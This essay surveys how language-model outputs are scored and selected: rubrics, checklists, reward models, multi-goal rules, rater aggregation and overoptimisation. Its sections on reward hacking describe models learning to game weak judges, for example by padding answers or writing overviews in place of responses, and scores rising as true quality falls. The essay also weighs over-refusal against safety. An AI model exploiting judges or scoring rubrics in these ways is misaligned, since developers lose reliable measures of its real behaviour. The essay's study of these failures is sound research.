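Showing the judge a reference answer accounted for 7.8 of the 12 points by which the best rubric beat the overall rating. Much of the benefit therefore came from expert knowledge, which a rubric is one way to provide. The same judge, GPT-4o-mini, also graded the final test on HealthBench, so the trained models may partly have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. The GPQA gain does not have this problem, because a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, but that gain is much smaller.

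Criteria derived from a reference answer can include content that isn't in that answer. In one published example, the question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene and how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence saying ethanol, which would earn 5 of the rubric's 24 positive points. Another 4 points are for explaining how "immulcifiers" work, a word that is apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". An answer that questioned the word could lose those points.

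In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) derived criteria for each instruction by having several small models answer it, then asking a larger model to list the ways such answers could fail and to weight each item from 0 to 100. A judge scored every item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores because single scores varied. When a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a given word, they averaged its result with the judge's score.

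They used the totals to pick the better of two answers to each instruction and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those choices. The table compares this with training on choices made by Skywork, a leading reward model, or by the same judge without a checklist. InFoBench and FollowBench test how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two columns give win rates in general conversation.

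| Training signal | InFoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge and programs with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists were the only method that improved results on all four of these benchmarks and on a fifth, IFEval. But the paper's title is too strong, since the reward model did better in general conversation, by more than eight points on AlpacaEval. Checklists also identified the safer of two answers only 71.4% of the time, against 93.0% for Skywork. Their clearest advantage is over an unaided judge. When a user asked for a Spanish translation, the judge without a checklist gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a string of fragments in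 several languages, but it gave the fragments 0 when asked about specific checklist items.

A best-of-n program can use the same scores to choose among drafts without training. Viswanathan and colleagues cite earlier work that found checklists useful at generation time. Criteria can also supplement an exact check. The 2026 survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical solution even when its final answer is right.

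### Gaming the judge and gaming the rubric

A model in training can learn to get high scores from the judge without meeting the criteria. Viswanathan and colleagues saw signs of this early on, when their models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They added to every checklist a requirement that the answer address the request directly and without padding.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They first compared several judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The table shows the results on medical criteria, as percentages of all verdicts.

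| Judge | Agrees with the panel | Wrongly says "met" | Wrongly says "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 1.0 |

The weaker judges err mostly by scoring too high. In the warfarin example, a judge might count B's mention of bleeding as a warning sign and award the 3 points. B would then have all 14 points and beat D. If the judge made this mistake 10% of the time, independently for each draft, the chance of at least one wrongly credited B or C among sixteen drafts would be 43%.

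The researchers then trained models on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular intervals, they measured what share of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training, while with GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%. HealthBench scores under the weaker judge peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of their gain.

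Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied claims as if the answer had stated them, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. A company can reduce the first kind of mistake by splitting compound criteria. For example, a judge might award all 3 points for "Gives warning signs and when to seek help" to an answer that gives only the warning signs.

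Using a stronger judge in training solved only part of the problem. On medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when its members had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

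Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content. Criteria that check for wanted content carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The warfarin rubric has the same weakness, since 13 of its 14 points are for content the answer should include. D would still get 13 if it also falsely claimed that aspirin is safe with warfarin. It is much easier to list what a good answer includes than all the ways it could mislead.

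This evidence is limited because the panel consists of language models, which may share blind spots or be biased against long answers, and because the researchers trained only one model per setting. They also did not test whether more criteria about errors would have prevented the decline. Gunjal and colleagues had found that removing the pitfalls from their rubrics made no difference to the HealthBench score, possibly because models are bad at predicting which mistakes other models will make. Still, the same three models produced both sets of the panel's verdicts, so a weak judge is unlikely to explain the reversal.

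Other researchers are working on remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that quality on unfamiliar tasks rises and then falls as training against a rubric continues. It proposes scoring a random subset of the criteria at each step so that the model doesn't train against a fixed rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair faulty criteria before training starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to observe when a model begins to exploit them.

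### Rules, character and judgement

A company could describe a conscientious pharmacist and ask the judge which draft such a person would write, instead of splitting helpfulness into criteria. Criteria are easier to apply consistently and to audit, but they fail in cases that their writer didn't foresee. The description covers those cases but leaves more of the decision to the judge.

The experiments favour a judge that reads criteria written for the question and then gives an overall verdict. *Rubrics as Rewards* got its best results this way. The method did better than adding up criteria with fixed weights, which Gunjal and colleagues describe as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. A judge that gave an overall verdict without any criteria did badly in both their comparison and Viswanathan and colleagues'. A short list of generic rules for all questions, such as "response is concise",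 also did worse than question-specific criteria. That result may not apply to a long and detailed statement of principles, which would give a judge much more guidance.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published statements of this kind for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec relies heavily on rules, illustrated with examples, but also leaves room for judgement. It ranks the authority of instructions from OpenAI, from businesses that build on its models and from users. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly describes the character and judgement the company hopes they will have, and explains why. It also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions.

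The companies have outlined how such documents affect training. In 2024, OpenAI presented deliberative alignment, a method in which a model learns the text of safety policies and practises reasoning about them. A judge model with access to the relevant policy then scores the model's answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. These rankings come closest to an objective in the sense used here.

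Neither document contains a scoring formula, so a reader can't tell from the text how much extra usefulness would justify a small risk of harm, or how the developer's judge would rank B and D. The published document therefore states a goal, and the objective depends on the judge's instructions, the choice of training examples and the judge itself.

### Standards for the role of an assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that preferences are the wrong target. If they are right, written criteria can state the goal directly and are not just an indirect way of satisfying users' preferences.

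People form preferences from values and reasons, often in a particular situation, and revise them as they learn or as their circumstances change. Other people and social norms also influence these preferences. If someone's preferences conflict over time or between situations, an instruction to satisfy them leaves it unclear which ones to satisfy. Asking what a better-informed user would want solves part of the problem, but it doesn't help when someone's values change for reasons other than better information.

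A single reward can still be reasonable for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against comfort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating a single reward as a measure of what is good for a person across all of life.

They also reinterpret the data behind reward models. Raters usually judge whether a response is good of its kind, by answering questions such as how well it follows the instructions, rather than say which answer they would want for themselves. Developers who train on these judgements are already fitting models to a standard, even if they describe the result as alignment with human preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this argument and adds that preference data stay fixed while users and society change.

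Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant as the target for a general-purpose assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user values. It helps with hard choices without pretending that one option is clearly best, leaves the user free to change their mind, and refuses to harm others on the user's behalf. People with a stake in the system should negotiate the detailed standards, which would differ between an assistant and a self-driving car, for example. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is more practical than adding up everyone's preferences, partly because people can debate a principle without discussing every training example.

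This view explains why E is a bad answer in the warfarin case even if 70% of users would give it a thumbs-up. Users' ratings are evidence about whether an answer is good, but a professional standard can take precedence over them.

The most immediate objection is that someone has to write the standards. A company's lawyers might define an assistant's role to exclude specific medical advice, which would make A, the refusal, the best answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that they can't settle what a good assistant does and leave it to collective decision. But the parties to a negotiation rarely have equal power, and a developer that writes the document, trains the judge and releases the model has far more influence than a patient. The proposal requires fair terms that each party could accept, and no existing system clearly meets that demanding condition.

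Preferences also still affect the negotiation, since people will argue for the standards they prefer. This does not defeat the proposal, because asking people which rule everyone should live under is different from asking which reply they liked. But written standards depend on many of the same human judgements as reward models, made earlier and in more general terms. Like preference data, standards can also become outdated.

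A search also optimises for a standard as the judge interprets it. A judge applying "Respects the user's autonomy" could favour B, which gives only the facts, or D, which gives the user more information to act on. If the judge consistently reads the phrase one way, that reading becomes the objective, whatever the negotiators intended. Publishing the judge's instructions and testing the judge on disputed cases would at least show the negotiators how it interprets their words.

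Even if everyone agrees on the criteria and the judge applies them perfectly, the result can still depend on the weights. A hospital might give brevity 1 point, while a user with a headache who wants a quick answer might give it 4. With the user's weight, B would beat D by 14 points to 13.

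## Combining several goals, several people and several answers

A rubric total is a weighted sum, so changing the weights can give the highest total to either the hospital's preferred answer or the user's. In other cases, there may be no weights that give the highest total to the answer everyone agrees is best.

Suppose a user asks a risky question and a search finds three drafts, each scored from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety. A refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. An incautious full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. A guarded answer, which helps but leaves out the riskiest details, scores 0.45 on both.

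With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety, the refusal totals 1 − w, the full answer w, and the guarded answer 0.45 for any w. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the two extremes, the refusal or the full answer, always scores higher than the guarded answer. If the guarded answer scored 0.55 on both goals, any w between 0.45 and 0.55 would select it. A weighted sum selects a compromise only if the compromise beats some average of the extremes, and at 0.45 the guarded answer falls slightly short. That is a poor reason to reject it, because the average of a refusal and a dangerous answer isn't a response that a user could receive.

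Other rules treat the same scores differently:

| Rule | What it selects | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The highest weighted total | Refusal or full answer |
| Constraint | The most helpful draft with a safety score of at least 0.4 | Guarded answer |
| Good-enough threshold | Any draft with at least 0.4 on both goals | Guarded answer |
| Strict priority | The safest draft, with helpfulness only breaking ties | Refusal |
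| Worst score | The draft whose lower score is highest | Guarded answer |

With constraints and thresholds, a small change in the limit can change the answer abruptly. If the developer raises the limit from 0.4 to 0.5, the constraint selects the refusal. Under the threshold rule, no draft passes on both goals, so the program needs a fallback. However, a threshold rule can save computation by stopping at the first draft that passes.

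A strict priority order suits absolute prohibitions but works badly with fine-grained scores. If safety ranks above helpfulness, helpfulness rarely affects the choice, because two drafts almost never tie on safety. A refusal with a safety score of 0.91 beats an excellent answer with 0.90.

The worst-score rule needs scores on a common scale, which reward models don't provide because their zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every helpfulness score doesn't change which answer the weighted sum selects. But the lower of each answer's two scores becomes 1 for the refusal, 0.45 for the guarded answer and 0 for the full answer, so the worst-score rule now selects the refusal.

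There are also rules between the sum and the worst score. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, list a smooth minimum among their options:

−(1/γ) log(Σ wᵢ exp(−γrᵢ))

Here rᵢ is the score for goal i and wᵢ is its weight. When γ is close to zero, the combined score is nearly the weighted average, and when γ is large, it is nearly the lowest score. With equal weights and γ = 1, the refusal and the full answer each get 0.38, so the guarded answer scores highest, at 0.45.

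### Limits that apply on average

Several methods apply such rules while the model is generating. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive a score for best-of-n from a limit on harm. Their method, LARA, uses one model to predict how helpful people would find an answer, r(x, y), and another to predict how harmful they would find it, c(x, y), which is the answer's cost. The aim is to maximise average helpfulness, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, while keeping the average cost at or below a chosen limit. A standard technique for constrained optimisation turns this into the score

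r(x, y) − λc(x, y)

where λ acts as a price for harm. Raising λ can only lower the average cost or leave it unchanged, so a program can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval, using sample answers to a small set of prompts. The developer states how much harm is tolerable on average, and the program works out the weight. If real users ask riskier questions than the calibration prompts, the weight may be too low.

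Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters. With best-of-n, values of λ below the calibrated one broke the limit, while higher values reduced helpfulness more than the limit required. Separate reward and cost models then scored answers to 1,024 prompts. For the Llama model, best-of-n with the calibrated λ of 0.6 had the best trade-off of the generation-time methods. Safe-RLHF, which changes the model's weights under the same kind of limit, did better.

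A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly the same ratings whether λ was zero, 0.6 or 2. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. Chittepu and colleagues argue that it merges the two goals into one impression of quality. That is plausible, but the specialised models may be measuring differences that few readers would notice.

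LARA's score is still a weighted sum, so it can't rank the guarded answer first. If cost is 1 minus safety, the full answer scores highest when λ is below 1, and the refusal scores highest when λ is above 1. A limit on average cost allows a system to mix these two answers. Suppose it gives the full answer to 60% of such questions and refuses the rest. Its average safety is 0.4, and its average helpfulness is 0.6, compared with 0.45 if it always gave the guarded answer. But more than half the users get an answer with a safety score of zero. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling only the average cost can miss rare but severe failures.

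*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) describes RMOD, a method that maximises the worst score across the goals when nobody knows the right weights. RMOD builds the text in short blocks, typically of 16 tokens. For each block, it draws 16 candidates and predicts how well an answer continued from each one would score on every goal. It then looks for the least favourable weights, under which even a good choice of candidates scores badly, and keeps the candidate with the highest total using those weights.

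On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4o judged whether the lower of each answer's two scores was better than that of the original model's answer. RMOD won 59.1% of these comparisons, and the same kind of decoding with equal weights won 57.6%. With 1,024 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so this is weak evidence that RMOD is better. Its advantage was larger when reward models did the scoring. In a separate test with up to ten goals, RMOD stayed ahead of equal weights. Both methods got worse as goals were added, which is unsurprising because each goal is another way for an answer to get a low score.

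RMOD might also miss the guarded answer. If the three drafts are equally probable, the least favourable weights are equal ones, under which the refusal and the full answer each total 0.5 and the guarded answer totals 0.45. This is because RMOD is designed to maximise the lowest average score on any goal, and choosing between the refusal and the full answer by coin toss averages 0.5 on both goals.

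*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) starts from the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one goal and requires the others to reach a threshold. To justify this, the researchers sorted a model's answers by a harmlessness score that ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so pushing the score higher would bring little further benefit. (A threshold of −12 could still let through nearly one harmful answer for every ten that pass.)

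SITAlign applies the threshold to the expected score at each token. It converts the threshold into a weight, as LARA does, but recalculates the weight at every step. With GPT-4 as the judge, its answers won or tied for helpfulness 22.3% more often than those of a decoder with a fixed weighted sum. The weighted decoder's answers were more harmless, so its weights may explain part of the gap. In one example, when a user asks which tools are needed to dismember a body, the weighted decoder refuses. SITAlign also declines, but suggests that someone with a lawful reason consult a funeral director or medical examiner, which is close to a guarded answer.

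A developer who wants every answer to meet a limit can check each complete draft against it. LaMDA, for example, discarded drafts whose predicted safety was too low. The check is only as reliable as the predictions, but because it applies to each draft separately, a refusal to one user can't offset a dangerous answer to another.

### When raters disagree

All these rules require a score for each goal. If the score comes from a reward model, training that model has already combined many raters' opinions, usually without anyone choosing how.

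Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as the rater's income or which goal the rater had in mind. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers compared equally often, the usual training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers the answer to another one. This matches a voting rule in which candidates earn points for their place in each voter's ranking.

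Suppose raters compare three of the warfarin answers. Sixty percent like brevity and rank the short "No" (B) first, the longer version (D) second and the refusal (A) last. The other 40% think that a "No" without warning signs is worse than no advice, so they rank D first, A second and B last.

| Answer | Preferred to B | Preferred to D | Preferred to A | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (short "No") | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
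| D (longer B) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| A (refusal) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks D first, although most raters think B is best. No rater ranks a refusal first, but if the developer had left refusals out of the comparisons, B would have won by 60 to 40.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like B claim to prefer the refusal to D, D's count falls to 40%, the refusal's rises to 50%, and B wins with 60%. Paid raters may have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might.

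Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants whose users mostly come from well-off families. These users slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to favour answers that leave it out. A minority then misses information that could determine whether they can afford college. Mentioning the grant would benefit users more on average, but the comparisons can't show this. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

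If raters differ only by random noise that affects all answers alike, Borda count and average benefit generally give the same ranking, so not every reward model is wrong. Average benefit is also not always the better rule. As Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, it can let a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

### Choosing the voting rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should make these decisions deliberately. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision, offers methods for deciding whose opinions count, what kind of feedback to collect and how to combine it. The argument seems strong to me because a developer who doesn't choose a rule ends up using Borda count by default. A survey, *AI Alignment From Social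 Choice Perspectives* (2026), adds that the theory's axioms, which state properties a fair rule should have, help identify conditions under which alignment methods provably fail.

However, the theory can't identify one correct rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the choice between B and D should not depend on where people rank A, and Borda count violates it in the example. A developer can therefore say which condition it gave up and why, but it can't claim neutrality. Conitzer and colleagues also worry that feedback from diverse people will be inconsistent and make the system's behaviour inconsistent.

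Some developers may prefer scores that show how much raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer. The range is narrow when everyone finds the answer acceptable and wide when some raters love it and others hate it. Developers who want to be cautious can then rank answers by a score near the bottom of each range.

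They tested this on data in which half the comparisons concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness, without giving the model labels to distinguish the two. The test used pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The first column of figures shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher, and the second shows how often it agreed with raters about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

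| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, low score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from the cautious ranking by low score, since the distributional model did worse than the ordinary one without it. Like the worst-score rule, this ranking has the drawback that a few raters who dislike an answer can push it far down the list. If 2% of raters object to any medical advice from a chatbot, a ranking by the lowest 1% of scores could put a refusal first for everyone.

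A personal objective avoids the vote by giving each user their own weights. The developer still has to learn those weights, and Son and colleagues cite research showing that demographic information does not necessarily predict what an individual wants. Asking users directly or learning from their past conversations may work better, but requires information that a new user hasn't provided. Personal weights also make it easier to give susceptible users the harmful replies they reward, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations. They don't help when an answer affects other people, who have no say in the user's weights.

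### Offering more than one answer

Voting rules are necessary only if everyone must get the same single answer. Suppose that 60% of users want answer X, 40% want Y, and the program can't tell who wants which. Always giving X satisfies 60%. Choosing at random in proportion to demand satisfies only 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, though it sounds fairer, because it often gives people the answer that the other group wanted. Offering both answers satisfies everyone, if they don't mind reading two.

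The objective then has to score a set of answers, F(x, y₁, …, yₖ). Best-of-k gives the set the score of its best member. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the average of this score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. For users with different tastes, a natural version lets each of them pick a favourite and averages the results:

F(x, y₁, …, yₖ) = average over users u of max rᵤ(x, yᵢ)

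Under this objective, {X, Y} scores 1, while {X, X} scores 0.6. A second copy of X adds nothing to the score, even though X is the more popular answer.

Repeated sampling is an inefficient way to build such a set. If a model generates X and Y in the proportions 60 to 40, two independent samples include both only 48% of the time and satisfy 76% of users on average. The problem gets worse as the number of options grows. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* points out that five samples from five equally likely kinds of solution include all five only 3.84% of the time.

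That paper trains five variants of one model together, and each contributes one answer. The variants share a frozen language model and differ only in small sets of added weights. When at least one variant answers correctly, the training rewards one of the correct variants, chosen at random. The reward is 0.8 if the other four variants failed and 0.2 if only one of them failed, so a variant gains most by solving problems that the others can't.

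On sudoku puzzles, pass@5 was 74.2% with five samples from a single model and 80.3% with the five variants. Giving the single model five times as many added weights left its pass@5 at 74.2%, so the gain did not come from size alone. The variants were highly specialised. All five solved the same puzzle only 6% of the time, and exactly one solved it 44% of the time.

Takakura and colleagues train one model to serve several rewards through best-of-n. They illustrate the idea with answers on a line from 0 to 1, where one user's reward is 1 − y² and another's is 1 − (1 − y)². The users' favourite answers are at opposite ends. A model trained on the average reward always answers 0.5, which gives both users 0.75. (Here the compromise is better than an average of the extremes, so the weighted sum selects it.)

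If each user can choose the better of two samples, the best model spreads its answers evenly along the line. Each user then averages 0.83, but a user who gets only one sample from this model averages 0.67, which is worse than the compromise.

The experiments followed the same pattern. When one reward favoured responses with a length of about 50 and another about 150, standard training produced medium-length responses that suited neither. Takakura and colleagues' training produced a mixture of short and long ones. Their models also balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than standard training when the best of four responses was chosen, but not when only one was drawn. Training for sets of answers therefore makes sense only if the product will draw several.

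Some of the benefit is available without training. The Best-of-K decoder from Ji and colleagues added only about one second to a running time of 15.8 seconds on MATH500. But it varies tokens rather than whole answers, and two answers that begin differently can still make the same point.

Offering a set of answers works better when people disagree about taste than when they disagree about fact. A reply that opens with B and puts D's warning signs underneath would serve both the user in a hurry and the hospital. A reply that offered both "No" and "Yes" would leave the choice to someone who can't recognise the bleeding risk and would rather take the tablet. If a program chooses instead, pass@k overstates how often the user gets a right answer, because it counts a set as a success if any answer in it is right, even when the program can't tell which one. In the sudoku experiment, a program can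 use the puzzle's rules to find the one correct grid among five. Essays and advice can't be checked this way, and if an unreliable reward model chooses the answer, a more varied set gives it more unusual answers to misjudge.

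## How hard an imperfect objective should be maximised

Drawing more answers, or more varied ones, gives an unreliable reward model more chances to score one wrongly. Two developers with the same language model and the same reward model can give users different answers if one draws 4 samples and the other draws 400. Developers therefore have to choose how hard to search as part of choosing the objective.

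Suppose again that raters' biases lift the wrong "Yes" (E) to a score of 1.6 in the warfarin example. D scores 1.5, B 1.0, C 0.9 and the refusal (A) 0. Best-of-n then gives correct advice unless the pool contains E or consists entirely of refusals:

| Draws | Average score of the answer | Correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 45% |
| 2 | 1.24 | 47% |
| 4 | 1.47 | 31% |
| 16 | 1.60 | 1% |

The second draw raises correctness slightly because it makes a refusal less likely. Further draws mainly make the pool more likely to contain E, so correctness then collapses while the average score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation, or reward hacking.

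### A price on moving away from the model

Best-of-n controls the strength of the search through the number of draws. A more general approach writes the strength into the objective. The developer looks for the distribution q over outputs that maximises

Σ q(y) r(x, y) − β KL(q‖p), where KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y|x)]

The first term is the average reward, and the weight β is the price of moving away from the model's own distribution p.

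The solution is the reward-weighted distribution behind the weighted votes described earlier, and a short rearrangement shows why. Define

q\*(y) = p(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(q\*/p) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r turns the whole objective into

β log Z − β KL(q‖q\*)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are equal, so the best choice is q = q\*. This distribution multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

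With the original scores, in which E gets 0.8, the optimum changes with β as follows. The last row gives the KL divergence in nats (natural-logarithm units).

| Answer | No optimisation | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (refusal) | 30% | 13% | 0.5% | 0% |
| B ("No", with the reason) | 18% | 22% | 15% | 1% |
| C (paraphrase of B) | 16% | 18% | 9% | 0.4% |
| D (longer B) | 11% | 22% | 67% | 98% |
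| E (wrong "Yes") | 25% | 25% | 9% | 0.2% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

A low β works well here because the scores rank the answers correctly. If E scores 1.6 instead, correct advice peaks at 48% at a β of about 1.5 and drops to 29% at β = 0.25.

The power distribution is a special case, as mentioned earlier. Talwar and colleagues obtain it by setting r to β(α − 1) log p(y|x).

### Training and best-of-n approach similar targets

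Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty adjusts a model's weights until its ordinary samples roughly follow q\*. Best-of-n moves the output distribution in much the same direction without training. Let F(y) be the share of the model's outputs that score no higher than y. Takakura and colleagues write the probability that best-of-n returns y as

n F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ p(y|x)

The KL divergence is the average of log(n F(y)ⁿ⁻¹) over the outputs that best-of-n returns. Among those outputs log F(y) averages −1/n, so the divergence is

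log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 1.8 nats for 16 draws and 3.2 for 64. These values are exact when no two outputs share a score and upper limits otherwise. In the warfarin example, where the same five answers keep recurring, best-of-16 with the original scores moves only 1.7 nats. Doubling the number of draws always adds less than 0.7 nats, so best-of-n is a fairly gentle optimiser at the pool sizes practical for most products.

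Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with n set to one plus a random number from a Poisson distribution. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this moves at most 0.007 nats further from the model than q\* does for the same average score. A developer can also run soft best-of-n, which picks one of n drafts with probability proportional to exp(r/β) and approaches q\* as n grows.

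### Measuring the decline

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines how soon this happens to reward models. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the OpenAI team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold reward.

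The gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the change in gold reward:

- best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

Both a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, a is how fast the gold reward climbs and b is how strongly the curve bends down. By the first formula, best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b) and has lost its whole gain at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 64 draws, the gain would be gone at about 890,000 draws.

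Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats, and the formula still held. This tested the formula more strictly than fitting a curve to existing results would have.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did for the same improvement. Some of that movement is unrelated to the reward, so a KL limit that suits one method is a poor guide to the right limit for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the small model's score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

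An explicit KL penalty did not raise the gold reward available at any given distance. It only made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping the run early would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, β in reinforcement learning mainly sets the stopping point, and the penalty offers no other protection if β is badly chosen.

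The same kind of curve appears with methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's comparisons and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the objective for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

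Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up can't capture the gap between what raters approve of and what helps the user. The small models may also share mistakes with the gold model, and the gold reward would not reflect those mistakes.

### Why quality falls while the score rises

Every score equals true quality plus an error. Searching for the highest score favours text with errors that raise its score as well as text of high quality, so the top-scoring text's score usually overstates its quality. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins and overpays.

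Suppose a draft's score is the sum of its quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 drafts then has an average score of 2.5 and an average quality of 1.25. With 64 drafts, these rise to 3.3 and 1.65. On average, half of the winning score is error, but the larger search still gives the user a better answer. Gao and colleagues prove that with such errors, quality always rises with the score, only more slowly. The winner's curse explains why the score overstates quality, but quality declines only if errors get worse among the highest-scoring drafts.

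Outputs get worse under a strong search partly because the search finds ones unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model that scores longer outputs higher may keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think most of the decline they saw came from such unfamiliar outputs.

Another reason is that errors may occasionally be enormous. Suppose one output in a million scores 1,000 because of a fault in the reward model, and scores otherwise average zero. A distribution that produces such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the original model has an average score of about 10. Its KL divergence from the original is only 0.08 nats, so a KL penalty barely discourages it, and 99% of its outputs are no better than before. If scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 1,000 would be so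 rare that the same change would produce a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

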